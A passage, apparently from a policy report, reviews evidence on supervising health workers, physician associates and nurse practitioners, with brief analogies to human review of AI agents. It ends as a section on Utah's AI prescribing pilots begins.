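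By April 2023, WHO's malaria advisers were calling effective care from village to hospital a "prerequisite" for introducing rectal artesunate. *Rectal artesunate suppositories for the pre-referral treatment of suspected severe malaria* (Watson, Peto and White, 2023) argues that this is backwards, because the drug does the most good where referral fails. By the paper's calculation, one dose reduces the number of parasites about 10,000-fold within 48 hours. Even if the surviving parasites multiplied tenfold every two days, they would need another eight days to return to a life-threatening level. Before then, most children could swallow artemisinin-based combination therapy, which a village health worker could supply. The calculation is persuasive for children who have severe malaria, although it rests on pharmacology, not on a trial in places without referral. The drug does nothing for children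 with sepsis, and the paper agrees that referral is preferable whenever possible.

WHO replaced its halt with new advice in July 2023, after *The use of rectal artesunate as a pre-referral treatment* (2023) took account of the independent review. WHO's field guide, *Pre-referral treatment with rectal artesunate of children with suspected severe malaria* (2023), followed in November. In it, WHO recommends a single dose for children under six when injectable artesunate is not available, followed by immediate referral. WHO also lists minimum requirements, such as reliable drug supplies and affordable transport, but tells countries to work towards them and not to base the decision to use the drug on them. White and colleagues find this ambiguous and worry that the long list will deter countries from using the drug.

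The guide also calls for a back-up plan when a child does not complete referral. A health worker should follow up and make sure the child gets a full course of ACT. If referral is delayed, the worker may repeat the suppository, but only in exceptional cases and while still trying to arrange the referral.

The success of an AI agent's escalation rule likewise depends on the team that receives the cases. Suppose an agent at a bank freezes a card after a suspicious payment and passes the case to a fraud team. If the team opens 65% of such cases in time and resolves 64% of those correctly, only about 42% of customers get the help they need, even if the agent escalates every case it should. Before relying on the rule, the bank should check that the team has the staff and authority to act. It should also track each case until someone resolves it, and it needs a back-up plan for cases that nobody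 opens, such as alerting a second team after a fixed time.

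## Trials that changed how health workers were supervised

The trials of nurses, counsellors and surgeons did not isolate the effect of supervision. Other researchers have tried to isolate it by supervising one group of workers and not another, or by changing what supervisors do. They have found clearer effects on how much work people do than on how well they do it. A study in Ethiopia of ways to check health workers' work found that supervisors can easily miss patients whom a worker should have referred.

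### How much supervision adds

Rowe, Rowe and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of strategies to improve health-care provider practices*, analysed 337 studies from 64 low- and middle-income countries. They measured most effects in percentage points, as the change in the group that got a new programme minus the change in the comparison group. For example, if the share of patients who get the right treatment rises from 40% to 60% at supervised clinics and from 42% to 47% at other clinics, the effect is 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points.

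The table gives the median effects for nurses, doctors and other professional health workers. The range covers the middle half of the results.

| Programme | Comparisons | Median improvement in points (range) | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital tools alone | 4 | 1.0 (−2.8 to 9.9) | Moderate |
| Printed information or job aids alone | 8 | 1.4 (−4.8 to 6.2) | Moderate |
| Training alone | 78 | 10.3 (6.1 to 20.7) | Low |
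| Supervision alone | 16 | 14.8 (6.2 to 25.2) | Moderate |
| Training and supervision | 26 | 18.0 (6.0 to 25.2) | Very low |
| Group problem-solving alone | 12 | 28.0 (12.1 to 41.7) | Low |

Job aids are materials such as a printed summary of treatment rules. In group problem-solving, staff work out together why care is going wrong and how to improve it. The median effect of group problem-solving looks large, but it fell to 12.1 points when Rowe and colleagues also counted programmes that combined it with other measures.

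The gap of about eight points between training with supervision (18.0) and training alone (10.3) may not be due to supervision, because the two figures come from different studies in different places. When Rowe and colleagues adjusted for the other parts of each programme and for some differences in setting, programmes with supervision did only 1.0 point better than programmes without it (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 3.9). The same calculation gave 6.4 points for training and 13.6 for group problem-solving.

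*The effectiveness of supervision strategies to improve health care provider practices* (Rowe, Ross-Degnan and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up analysis, has more direct evidence. It found four comparisons in which both groups got the same programme and only one also got routine supervision. The median gain from supervision was 4.1 points, with a range of 0 to 7.1. All four had a high or very high risk of bias. Supervision is therefore probably better than no help, but it may add little to a programme that already supports its workers in other ways.

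The evidence is weak in other respects too. More than a third of the studies in the 2018 review followed workers for three months or less. The effect of supervision alone ranged from a decline of 6 points to a gain of 56, so the average does not reliably predict what any one programme will achieve. For the same reason, a company that assigns staff to review an AI agent's work should measure how many errors the reviewers correct, rather than assume that review works because it usually helps elsewhere.

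For community health workers, the 2022 analysis found only four eligible studies of supervision, and their results varied too much to summarise.

### The dashboard trial in Mali

Whidden, Kayentao and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Community Health Worker performance by using a personalised feedback dashboard*, report a trial on the outskirts of Bamako, Mali's capital. The community health workers there went from door to door looking for sick people, treated children at home and referred patients to health centres. Eight full-time supervisors each oversaw 15 to 20 of them. Once a month, every worker had a supervision session of about three hours:

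1. The supervisor visited homes in the worker's area without the worker, and asked residents how often the worker came and what care they had received.
2. The supervisor then watched the worker visit other homes.
3. The two met privately for about 45 minutes to discuss the worker's strengths and weaknesses.

The researchers randomly assigned 148 workers to receive this supervision with or without a dashboard. In the dashboard group, the supervisor brought a chart to the private meeting. It showed how many homes the worker had visited in the previous month, how many sick children under five the worker had treated within 24 hours of first symptoms, and how many the worker had treated without any of 23 possible errors. It also showed the same figures for the best-performing worker.

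| Measure | With dashboard, before and after | Without dashboard, before and after | Effect of dashboard (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home visits per month | 295, then 544 | 292, then 501 | 39.9 (3.6 to 76.3) |
| Children treated within 24 hours | 71.0%, then 86.6% | 71.1%, then 82.7% | 4.2 points (−2.4 to 10.8) |
| Children treated without error | 52.3%, then 71.0% | 49.1%, then 63.4% | 4.6 points (−1.6 to 10.7) |

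The dashboard led to about 8% more visits than supervision without it. Its effect on quality is uncertain, since the confidence interval runs from a slight fall of 1.6 points to a substantial gain. The interval excludes a larger fall, so Whidden and colleagues reasonably conclude that workers did not sacrifice quality for quantity. But the researchers measured quality from forms that the workers filled in themselves, and a worker who overlooked a symptom could complete a form that showed no error.

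The trial may also have underestimated the dashboard's effect. Each supervisor had workers in both groups and led weekly meetings that mixed them, so lessons from the dashboards could reach everyone. The error counts unfairly included some cases where workers could not give zinc to children with diarrhoea because of a national shortage.

Both groups improved much more over the nine months than the dashboard can explain. The monthly sessions may be the reason, but every worker had them, so there was no comparison group for the sessions. About half the workers had no previous experience and may have improved simply because they were learning the job.

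Other research gives some support for showing workers the best performer's figures. Cochrane's review *Audit and feedback* concludes that feedback may work best when people can compare themselves with high-performing colleagues. According to EMPHN's *Rebuilding A&F in general practice* (2026), the 292 trials in the 2025 version of that review found an average improvement of 6.2 percentage points. However, the review's abstract reports that doctors received the feedback in 81% of the studies and that only 9% took place in low- or middle-income countries.

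### More home visits in South Africa

A larger increase in work does not guarantee better health. In *The effect of supervision on community health workers' effectiveness with households*, Rotheram-Borus, le Roux and colleagues (2023) randomised eight rural clinics whose community health workers were supposed to visit pregnant women and new mothers. At four clinics, the workers kept their government supervisors, who did not check whether visits took place. At the other four, experienced supervisors from a charity joined workers on home visits, unannounced, about once every two weeks. These workers also logged each visit on a phone that recorded the location.

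At each of four interviews over two years, fewer than 10% of mothers in the first group said that a worker had visited them, compared with more than 60% in the second group. Yet only one of 13 health outcomes improved significantly, short of the minimum of three that the researchers had set in advance. The improvement was among mothers with HIV, who reported taking their medication more reliably. Breastfeeding at six months was also more common in the second group (49.4% against 39.7%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

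The trial had only eight clinics, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The mothers also had fewer problems than the researchers expected, which left less to improve. About 4% had symptoms of depression at the start, compared with 25% to 35% in earlier studies around cities. Rotheram-Borus and colleagues suspect that recruitment also matters, because the charity had chosen its own workers in earlier, more successful trials. In this trial, it supervised workers the government had already hired, and it could not dismiss them.

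Even the increase in visits may not be entirely due to supervision, because workers in the second group also received equipment such as scales and thermometers. But the difference is so large that supervision probably explains much of it.

### Which errors each method can detect

*Assessing the Quality of Sick Child Care Provided by Community Health Workers* (Miller, Amouzou and colleagues, 2015) compared ways of checking health workers' care of 257 sick children in Ethiopia. An observer watched the workers treat the children, and a second clinician then examined each child again to establish what was wrong. The researchers used this combination as their standard, and tested how well they could have judged the care from the workers' records alone or observation alone.

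The records were close to the standard on average but often wrong about which children had been mismanaged. Judged by the records, workers had managed 66% of children correctly, against 63% by the standard. For severely ill children, both figures were about 32%. Yet the records showed errors for only 11 of the 25 severely ill children whom workers had mismanaged, and wrongly showed errors for six of the 12 whom workers had managed correctly.

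Missed referrals were even harder to find. Of the 61 children who needed referral, workers failed to refer 29 correctly. Record review identified nine of those failures, and observation alone identified four. A worker who misses a danger sign does not write it down, so the child appears in the record as mildly ill and suitably treated. The observers had a similar problem because they compared the treatment with the worker's own diagnosis. Miller and colleagues recommend that observers note the child's symptoms themselves and do any examination the worker skipped.

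The same problem can arise when a person checks the work of an AI agent that processes insurance claims. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary will miss any contradiction that the agent overlooked. To catch these, the reviewer has to read the original documents for at least a sample of the claims that the agent did not escalate.

**Direct observation** is the best way to judge how a worker questions, examines and advises a patient, and it lets the supervisor correct mistakes at once. But it covers few cases, and people may take more care when watched. In Ethiopia, the records showed correct care for 66% of observed children and 68% of children seen before the researchers arrived, which suggests that observation had little effect. However, the comparison relied on the same flawed records, and Miller and colleagues note that earlier studies found substantially better performance under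 observation.

**Auditing records** is cheap and covers work that nobody watched, including the treatment of rare illnesses. A supervisor can find treatments that do not match the recorded symptoms. But in Ethiopia, the records showed only five of the 13 errors in dose, timing or length of treatment that observers had noticed, so audits can overlook treatment errors as well as missed symptoms.

Supervisors who visit patients without the health worker can discover visits that never happened, rude behaviour and advice that a family did not understand, but most patients can't tell whether a diagnosis was right. In Mali, supervisors also phoned two randomly chosen households per worker each month to confirm recorded visits, and found no falsified records. If a worker had invented 10% of visits, the calls would have had a 19% chance of exposing this in any one month and an 85% chance over nine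 months.

**Peer review** draws on people who know the practical difficulties of the job, and it takes less of the experts' time. But peers who had the same training may share the same misunderstandings, and peers in Goa may have overlooked some bad counselling sessions. Peer review added 3.6 points in the only study where Rowe and colleagues could isolate its effect.

### Frequency, workload and checklists

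Nobody has established how often supervisors should visit. In one trial, primary school teachers who treated malaria did 7.5 points better when supervised every month rather than every two months. Among professional health workers, Rowe and colleagues found no sign that more visits helped. They point out that supervisors may visit struggling clinics more often, which would hide a benefit.

*Impact of Different Levels of Supervision*, a study of severely malnourished children in Mali, found better results where community health workers were supervised than where they were not. Intensive supervision did not produce better results than light supervision. The study compared areas, so other local differences may have influenced the results.

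*Improving pneumonia case-management in Benin* reports a trial in which supervisors made only 339 of 1,186 planned visits (29%). Even so, the share of children who received recommended care was 27 percentage points higher than in areas with routine supervision, according to *Supervising community health workers in low-income countries* (Hill, Dumbaugh and colleagues, 2014). This is weak evidence about supervision itself, because the programme also included workshops, job aids and awards, and slow training had forced the researchers to abandon the randomised comparison.

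Westgate, Musoke and colleagues (2021), in *Community health workers at the dawn of a new era*, reviewed 29 large programmes and judged supervision to be weak in 15. Liberia has one full-time supervisor for every 10 community health workers, and Pakistan has one for every 25. These ratios are staffing decisions rather than trial results, but a programme can check whether its own ratio is feasible. With 20 workers, the monthly sessions in the Mali trial would take 60 hours a month, and the weekly group meetings about eight more, before travel and paperwork. A full-time supervisor can do that, but a clinic nurse with patients to see probably can't. In 26 of the 29 programmes, staff from clinics or district offices did at least some of the supervising.

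Cost also limits supervision. In the few studies with usable figures, the median cost of one supervision visit to a professional health worker was $46, with a range of $10 to $343. At the median, monthly visits would cost about $550 a year per worker. For comparison, the part-time community health workers in the Mali trial earned about $840 a year.

Supervision can also become just filling in forms. Rowe and colleagues found no clear evidence that supervisors who used a standard checklist were more effective. Supervision was 14 to 21 points more effective where supervisors solved problems with workers, and 9 to 12 points more effective where supervisors were themselves supervised. These estimates are suggestive at best, because the researchers tested many features and accepted a looser standard of statistical significance than usual. In Zambia's Kalabo District, almost half the community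 health workers got no benefit from supervision visits because the visits were of poor quality, according to *Increasing community health worker productivity and effectiveness*.

Good supervisors can't make up for missing supplies. In a Pakistani trial described by Westgate and colleagues, extra training made supervisors better at giving feedback, but the workers they supervised lacked medicines. Only 18% of caregivers in that group said the workers could treat diarrhoea and pneumonia.

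### Digital and AI tools for supervisors

In a Zambian trial that Westgate and colleagues describe, community health workers sent reports and ordered supplies by phone, and supervisors received automatic reminders to visit them. The system made supplies easier to manage but did not increase the number of workers who had a monthly supervision visit.

AI tools for supervisors are newer, and there is little evidence about them. D-tree's *The chatbot changing community health supervision in Zanzibar* describes a WhatsApp chatbot that supervisors use in Swahili. The chatbot reviews each month's health data and identifies trends, such as a rise in diarrhoea. If the supervisor wants help, it supplies an agenda, talking points and the relevant treatment rules for the monthly meeting with community health workers.

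All the supervisors in D-tree's chatbot pilot reported feeling fully prepared for their meetings, and 95% said they were more confident about answering questions accurately. D-tree does not say how many took part and gives no results for the quality of care or patients' health. It hopes to offer the chatbot to every community health supervisor in Zanzibar. As described, the chatbot helps supervisors give better advice but does not check individual workers' decisions.

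Other proposals are at a similar stage. In *Deploying Smartphone-Based Artificial Intelligence Interventions to Community Health Workers*, Hodges, Crissman and colleagues (2025) studied AI applications in Uganda, Rwanda and Nigeria and described gaps in supervision as an opportunity for such tools. *Postgraduate General Practice Training Under Early Clinical Responsibility*, a 2026 review of family doctor training, concludes that AI can help supervisors review records and draft feedback, but argues that it can't take over clinical supervision, which requires judgement and legal accountability.

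Even an AI system that read every record could not recover symptoms that a worker never wrote down. In the Ethiopian study, the researchers reviewed the record of every observed child who had a usable one, but missed 20 of the 29 failed referrals.

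## Physician associates and nurse practitioners seeing undiagnosed patients

The nurses in STRETCH prescribed for people who already had an HIV diagnosis, and the hernia surgeons in Sierra Leone operated on men whom researchers had examined first. It is harder to delegate the care of "undifferentiated" patients, who have a new symptom that no qualified clinician has assessed. Supervisors can't use a list to exclude these patients by illness, because the task is to work out what the illness is. In the Ethiopian study, health workers who saw undiagnosed children failed to refer almost half of those who needed referral.

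People in England have argued since 2024 over whether physician associates should see patients who have not yet been diagnosed, but there is little research to settle the question. Better evidence comes from emergency departments in the United States, but it concerns nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training who can practise without a doctor's supervision in some settings.

### How physician associates came to cover for doctors

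Physician associates (PAs) take histories, examine patients and help to plan treatment under a doctor's supervision, after much shorter training than a doctor's. The National Health Service (NHS) introduced them in the early 2000s with little opposition. *The Leng review* (Leng, 2025), an independent review for the government, found that problems grew as the number of PAs rose over the past ten years. Nobody had set out nationally what the role was for. Where services were short of doctors, managers sometimes used PAs instead, without allowing for their more limited training or making sure that supervisors had the time and skills to oversee them. Leng could find no clear rationale for this substitution and thought managers probably did it for convenience.

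*Physician associates in general practice*, from the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, quotes one version of the contract for networks of general practices. That version let physician associates (PAs) be the first to see patients with undiagnosed problems. PAs could settle on a working diagnosis and a plan if the named GP supervisor was satisfied with the safeguards.

The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, began regulating PAs in December 2024 but set no hard limits on their scope. Anaesthetists United and the parents of Emily Chesterton, who died after seeing a PA, challenged this in court. They argued that associates without such limits are more likely to work outside their competence (High Court, 2025). The judge rejected the claim, holding that the regulator had acted rationally because hard limits could stop associates from doing work they were competent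 to do (Healthcare Management, *High Court dismisses judicial review over regulation of PAs*).

### What the Leng review found

Leng commissioned a literature review and invited hospitals and researchers to send unpublished audits. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, searched coroners' reports, whistleblowers' files and a national database of safety incidents. Hospital trusts supplied five years of figures on "never events", and 8,558 frontline staff answered a survey. Leng also drew on three patient focus groups, three expert panels, and visits to hospitals and practices.

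The research on PAs in general practice did not provide compelling evidence that they were either safe or unsafe. Most hospital studies were small and took place in emergency departments. They usually compared PAs with doctors in their second year after medical school, so even a firm finding of no difference would not have shown that PAs matched experienced doctors. Few studies took account of how ill the patients were or how closely the PAs were supervised.

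More physician associates (PAs) than expected appeared in coroners' reports on preventable deaths, but fewer than expected appeared in the never-event figures. Never events are errors such as operating on the wrong part of the body. They do not include missed diagnoses, so the low figure is little evidence that PAs are safe with undiagnosed patients. *Physician associates and anaesthetic associates in UK* (Greenhalgh and McKee, 2025) found no studies of safety incidents.

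Many doctors told the review that supervision took a lot of time, that they had no training in it and that they did not understand how it was supposed to work. They also said that supervising doctors regularly caught potential safety incidents. If that is right, PAs' results are partly due to their supervisors, and could get worse if the same supervisors had more people to watch. To measure how safe PAs' own decisions are, researchers would have to record each decision before the supervisor changed it.

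Leng saw no convincing reason to abolish the physician associate role but thought it should change. The review proposed renaming it "physician assistant" to make the role clearer to patients. Bereaved relatives had said they would have sought further help if they had known no doctor was involved.

Recommendation 4 is that physician associates (PAs) should not see undifferentiated patients except under clearly defined national protocols. NHS England (2025) explains that the safety concerns were almost always about diagnosis and initial treatment, particularly in general practice and emergency departments. Until the protocols were ready, it limited PAs to seeing adults triaged as having minor ailments.

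Under recommendation 5, newly qualified PAs should spend at least two years in hospitals or other secondary care before they work in general practice or mental health. In its guidance on PAs' scope, the Royal College of General Practitioners cites as a reason for caution that general practice offers fewer chances to ask a senior colleague for help on the spot. Greenhalgh and McKee also found that PAs seemed to struggle in general practice because they worked more independently, with more varied patients and less certain decisions. Two years of experience is easy to verify, but it does not establish competence in the way that the consultants' assessments of hernia surgeons did.

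Under Recommendation 6, each physician associate would have a named doctor who takes overall responsibility and acts as line manager, within a team led by a senior clinician. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on the day they were published.

### The October 2026 draft protocol

In October 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care began consulting on a draft of the national protocol. Under the draft, PAs could see undifferentiated patients on two main conditions: they would have to work in a multidisciplinary team led by a consultant, the most senior grade of hospital doctor, and a doctor would have to make the final diagnosis (Pye, 2026, *BMA criticises proposals for PAs to see some undifferentiated patients*).

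The fullest public account of the other terms comes from an opponent, the campaign group Doctors' Association UK (DAUK). According to DAUK (2026), the day-to-day supervisor could be a doctor still in specialist training, usually in the fourth year, and could oversee up to three PAs. In general practice, PAs could see patients with "minor ailments" after triage. A GP would review the list of patients and stay on site. The protocol would be advisory, so it would create no directly enforceable legal duties.

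| Rule | Undifferentiated patients a PA may see | Doctor's part |
|---|---|---|
| Practice network contract | Any, if the supervisor is satisfied with the safeguards | Named GP supervises |
| NHS England's interim rule | Adults with minor ailments after triage | Named supervisor reviews the role of experienced PAs |
| Draft protocol, hospitals | Those seen within a consultant-led team | Supervisor discusses the patient, and a doctor makes the final diagnosis |
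| Draft protocol, general practice | Those with minor ailments after triage | GP reviews the list and is available on site |
| BMA's position | None | Doctor assesses the patient |

If a doctor must make the final diagnosis, the value of this prior review depends on what the doctor knows about the patient. DAUK's open letter *Senior physicians call on the RCP to uphold its 2024 EGM mandate* (2026) quotes the draft as requiring a setting "where patients are discussed with a clinical supervisor". A supervisor who only discusses a patient relies on the PA's history and examination. If the PA did not ask about weight loss or missed a lump, the supervisor will not hear of it and may confirm a diagnosis that fits the incomplete account. Reviewers in Ethiopia missed most of the failed referrals for much the same reason. A supervisor who also sees the patient can catch such an omission, but using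 a PA then saves less of the supervisor's time.

The number of PAs per supervisor also matters. If three PAs each saw two new patients an hour, they would bring six patients an hour to their supervisor, who would need the whole hour to spend ten minutes on each.

### Whether triage can find the safe cases

DAUK's co-chair, Matt Kneale, objects that nobody can tell at triage which apparently minor complaint is caused by a serious disease. Kneale argues that broad and deep training teaches doctors to notice what does not fit the obvious diagnosis, and that a checklist cannot replace this.

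In an invented example, 10 of every 1,000 patients who contact a practice with a new symptom have a serious illness. Triage staff send eight of those 10 to a GP, along with 200 people who have nothing serious. The other 792 go to a PA as minor ailments, and two of them are seriously ill. Triage has reduced the chance that a patient sent to the PA is seriously ill from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 400. But a PA who sees 15 of these patients a day will still see a seriously ill one about every five weeks, and nothing on the PA's list will distinguish that patient from the rest.

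The objection is correct that triage misses some seriously ill patients. But doctors also miss serious illness in people who seem well, so this risk alone doesn't mean PAs should see none of these patients. The important figure is how many more serious illnesses a PA with a supervisor's help would miss than a GP, and no study has measured it.

The case for the draft protocol is strongest in hospitals, where senior doctors are close by and the protocol does not depend on triage alone. Greenhalgh and McKee found some studies suggesting that PAs could work in emergency departments with suitable supervision and low-risk patients, but considered those findings preliminary. In the Leng review, staff said that PAs improved access, freed up doctors' time and gave hospital wards more continuity. In general practice, the draft protocol would also be stricter than the contract that only required a GP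 to be satisfied with the safeguards.

DAUK objects, with good reason, that what a PA may do would depend on the named supervisor's confidence in that PA. A supervisor under pressure to clear a waiting room has an incentive to feel confident, and the role expanded earlier through local decisions of this kind. In the Leng review's survey, PAs were significantly more likely than doctors to consider certain tasks appropriate for PAs, so a PA and a supervising doctor might disagree about the boundary even when both act in good faith.

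Doctors have their own interests in the dispute. In a DAUK survey of more than 680 doctors, 72.6% said that working with PAs had reduced training opportunities. In June 2026 the BMA also wrote to the health secretary about the "dangerous substitution of doctors" by advanced practitioners (Harland, 2026, *BMA writes to health secretary over ANP ‘concerns’*). These interests are a reason to ask for data, but they do not weaken the point about triage.

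### Where the consultation and the court case stand

The consultation was still open on 4 December 2026. Pye (2026), in *PA consultation 'lacks transparency' as stakeholders remain unpublished, says BMA*, reports that the government had approached 84 organisations but refused to name them because it said publicity could discourage candid discussion. The Royal College of Physicians says it neither developed nor endorsed the draft. Thirty-nine of its members and fellows had signed the open letter asking it to reject the draft outright. Martin McKee, co-author of the 2025 research review, was one of the public signatories.

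The Royal College of Radiologists has proposed a narrower scope for PAs in its own field. Its draft guidance would bar PAs in interventional radiology and clinical oncology from assessing patients with new symptoms, prescribing drugs or planning radiotherapy (Waters, 2026, *PAs' work in radiology defined in draft guidance by college*). If other specialties do the same, the national protocol may matter less than each college's rules.

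The PAs' union, United Medical Associate Professionals, has challenged the restrictions in court. In August 2025 it asked for an urgent order to halt them, which a judge refused (barristers' chambers 11KBW, 2025). In July 2026 another High Court judge, MacDonald, refused permission for a full judicial review on every ground (*Notification of the Judge's decision*, 2026). The union renewed its application at a hearing in September, after which Mr Justice Sheldon reserved judgment (Fitness to Practise News, *High Court considers challenge to implementation of Leng Review*, 2026).

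Leng found no evidence that associates were unsafe, as supporters of the union's case argue, but the research did not show that they were safe either. The court did not have to decide how much weight to give this evidence, because disagreement about that was not a ground for judicial review. MacDonald asked whether it was arguable that ministers had acted irrationally, and noted that the review had acknowledged the gaps in its evidence.

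The restrictions are taking effect slowly. A year after the review, the BMA (2026) complained that the NHS had still not implemented many of the recommendations.

### Nurse practitioners in veterans' emergency departments

In December 2016, the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, allowed nurse practitioners to work without physician supervision. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) uses records of 1.1 million emergency visits to compare nurse practitioners with physicians. An earlier version of the study covered 156 nurse practitioners and 1,348 physicians at 44 sites, according to *Productivity varies between physicians and NPs, economists suggest* (Becker's Hospital Review). The results below come from the version revised in December 2025.

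Departments gave nurse practitioners healthier patients, so a direct comparison would have been misleading. Chan and Chen instead compared patients who arrived at the same department in the same year and month, on the same day of the week and at the same hour, but with different numbers of nurse practitioners on duty. Patients do not normally know the rota, so which patients arrived on which shift was close to random.

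In an invented example, visits average 200 minutes on Tuesday evenings when no nurse practitioner is on duty. On Tuesday evenings when one is on duty and sees 30% of the patients, the average for all patients is 206 minutes. If the rota affects visit length only through who treats the patient, those 30% account for the whole six-minute increase, so seeing the nurse practitioner lengthens their visits by an average of 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20 minutes. Economists call this method instrumental variables.

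The method would fail if, for example, departments put more nurse practitioners on duty when they expected sicker patients. Chan and Chen found that patients' characteristics were similar however many nurse practitioners were working. The results also held when they accounted for patient numbers, total staffing and waiting times. They found no sign that nurse practitioners slowed the physicians around them.

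On average, nurse practitioners increased the length of a visit by 11% and the cost of emergency care by 7%. Their patients were 20% more likely to have a preventable hospitalisation (an admission that good earlier care can often avoid) in the next 30 days. Deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly, but the 95% confidence interval, from 3.4 fewer to 1.1 more deaths per 1,000 patients, does not rule out a small increase.

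In a simple comparison without the rota method, nurse practitioners appeared to use fewer resources than physicians and to have fewer preventable hospitalisations among their patients. The distortion illustrated by the invented caesarean figures was large enough here to reverse the result.

Nurse practitioners ordered more scans and other radiology tests and requested more formal specialist consultations, which may partly explain the longer visits. They also prescribed fewer opioids and more antibiotics. This might reflect caution, since it is especially dangerous to wrongly prescribe an opioid or wrongly withhold an antibiotic. Yet more of their patients returned to an emergency department with an infection. The gap in some outcomes was narrower among clinicians who had seen more patients, overall or with the same diagnosis, which suggests that experience can make up for some of the difference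 in training.

The differences between nurse practitioners and physicians in length of visit, cost and hospital admission were smaller for patients with less severe problems and fewer other illnesses. Chan and Chen estimate that giving nurse practitioners a quarter of all emergency patients, rather than none, would cost the veterans' system a net $129 million a year, even though nurse practitioners earn half as much as physicians. If that quarter were the least complex patients, the net cost would be roughly $26 million. These figures assume that physicians could otherwise treat everyone. A department that cannot recruit more physicians also has to consider the harm from longer waits without nurse practitioners.

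The Emergency Nurses Association was concerned about the study's methods and its implication that nurses contribute less than they do, according to *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*. The American Medical Association, which opposes independent practice by nurse practitioners, welcomed the study and notes in *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED* that the *American Economic Review* has since published it. Neither organisation is neutral. The rota method is convincing, but the study tested unsupervised nurse practitioners in one American system, so it cannot be used to predict how English PAs would perform with a doctor confirming each diagnosis.

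### How far the two professions overlap

Chan and Chen also estimated the performance of individual clinicians. Some clinicians would look good or bad by luck, so the raw estimates are more spread out than true performance. Chan and Chen used a statistical method to remove that extra spread.

Productivity varied more within each profession than between them. A clinician at the 25th percentile of productivity generated about $900,000 more medical spending a year than one in the same profession at the 75th percentile, while the average gap between the professions was about a third of that. The nurse practitioner outperformed the physician in up to 38% of random pairs, compared with the 50% expected if the professions performed identically.

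The two professions can differ on average and still overlap a great deal, as a rough calculation shows. If performance in each profession follows a bell curve of the same width, the middle half of each curve spans 1.35 standard deviations. A span of $900,000 then implies a standard deviation of about $667,000, so the $300,000 gap between the averages is 0.45 standard deviations. The difference between a randomly chosen nurse practitioner and a randomly chosen physician has a standard deviation √2 times as large, which makes the gap 0.45 ÷ √2 = 0.32 of those larger standard deviations. The nurse practitioner would therefore perform better about 37.5% of the time.

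Managers did not seem to use these individual differences. Departments gave simpler cases to nurse practitioners as a group, but within each profession the better performers did not get harder cases. Performance also had little connection with pay.

### Older trials in primary care

Earlier research found much less difference between nurses and doctors. Laurant and colleagues' 2005 Cochrane review covered mainly small randomised trials in primary care that found no significant differences in results. But they warned that only one study was large enough to assess whether care was equivalent, and that follow-up rarely exceeded a year. Chan and Chen add that some trials compared fewer than 10 nurse practitioners with fewer than 10 physicians. Because individual clinicians vary so much, a trial that small could miss a real difference between the professions, or show a difference only because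 it happened to include an unusually good doctor.

The two bodies of evidence may still be compatible, because primary care has many simpler cases and the gap in the veterans' study was smaller for those. Chan and Chen also cite a 2025 study by Currie and Zhang, which found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants may do no worse than physicians in the veterans' primary care clinics. Most of its data came from before 2017, when physicians generally had to supervise both groups. Easier patients or supervision could explain the better result, but comparing the two studies can't separate their effects.

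Simple cases in primary care are also easier to recognise afterwards than at the start. Even if a trial finds similar average results for people with coughs and sore throats, it can easily include too few people with a hidden cancer to show which type of clinician would be more likely to find it.

### Job title, type of case or individual performance

A rule based on job title is easy to apply and easy for patients to understand, and it guarantees a minimum of training. But it would rank 38% of random pairs in the wrong order in the veterans' hospitals, and the only two trainees who failed the hernia course in Sierra Leone were doctors. Title is a reasonable guide when nothing else is known about a worker, but it doesn't justify ignoring good information about what that worker can do.

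The evidence for limiting scope by type of case is better, provided staff can identify the type in advance. Chan and Chen measured complexity partly by patients' other illnesses, many of which are on record before the patient arrives. A department could use those records to send frail patients to physicians. That rule would not protect an otherwise healthy 30-year-old whose leg pain is the first sign of a blood clot. To protect patients like that, a second person has to examine them, or at least question them directly.

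Measured individual performance would be the fairest basis for setting supervision boundaries, and the large differences within professions suggest that it could help a lot. Measurement works well for frequent outcomes but is much harder for rare errors. If 10% of clinicians' patients normally return within a week, an employer would have an 80% chance of detecting a clinician with twice that rate from fewer than 100 patients, at the usual standard of statistical significance. If clinicians normally miss a serious illness in one of every 1,000 patients, detecting a clinician who misses twice as many would take about 10,000 patients, or three years' work at 15 patients a day. The employer would also have to find out what happened to every patient.

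It would therefore be sensible to use title and training to decide who may start, keep patients with known risks out of a beginner's scope, and widen that scope as good results on common outcomes accumulate. Those results would not justify removing the check for rare, serious illness, because they contain almost no information about it.

An AI agent that answers a housing association's repair requests also handles problems that nobody has diagnosed yet. A tenant might write that the gas boiler keeps going out and mention having had headaches all week. The agent could treat this as a routine repair and book an engineer for next Thursday, although the headaches may be a sign of carbon monoxide poisoning. A rule that every message about a gas appliance goes immediately to a person would catch this case even if the agent didn't recognise the danger, but it would miss a message that mentions only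 the headaches and a stuffy flat.

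## AI systems that prescribe medicines in Utah, and Britain's plan for staged approval

Utah has allowed companies to test AI systems that prescribe medicines, with doctors checking less as each system builds a track record. Doctronic, the first company to take part, has a system that renews prescriptions a clinician has already written. Nolla Health's system, which started in October 2026, decides whether a patient has mild acne and writes the first prescription. Its patients may never have had a diagnosis, and the Leng review recommended that physician associates see undiagnosed patients only under national protocols. In Britain, a national commission has proposed a similar staged approach for medical AI in general.

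### How Utah relaxes its rules

Utah's legislature created the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can suspend or adjust a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, and can extend that period twice. The agency that enforces the rule has to agree, which for prescribing is the Division of Professional Licensing. The office uses these temporary changes to gather evidence on whether the rule should change.

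The office is less willing to test a use of AI if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, much as Tomašev and colleagues recommend. Every prescribing pilot so far excludes controlled substances, and the pilots also exclude emergencies and patients whose condition is unstable.

### Doctronic's renewals

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed in October 2025. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug or change a dose, and patients can have only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician. A renewal works as follows:

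1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
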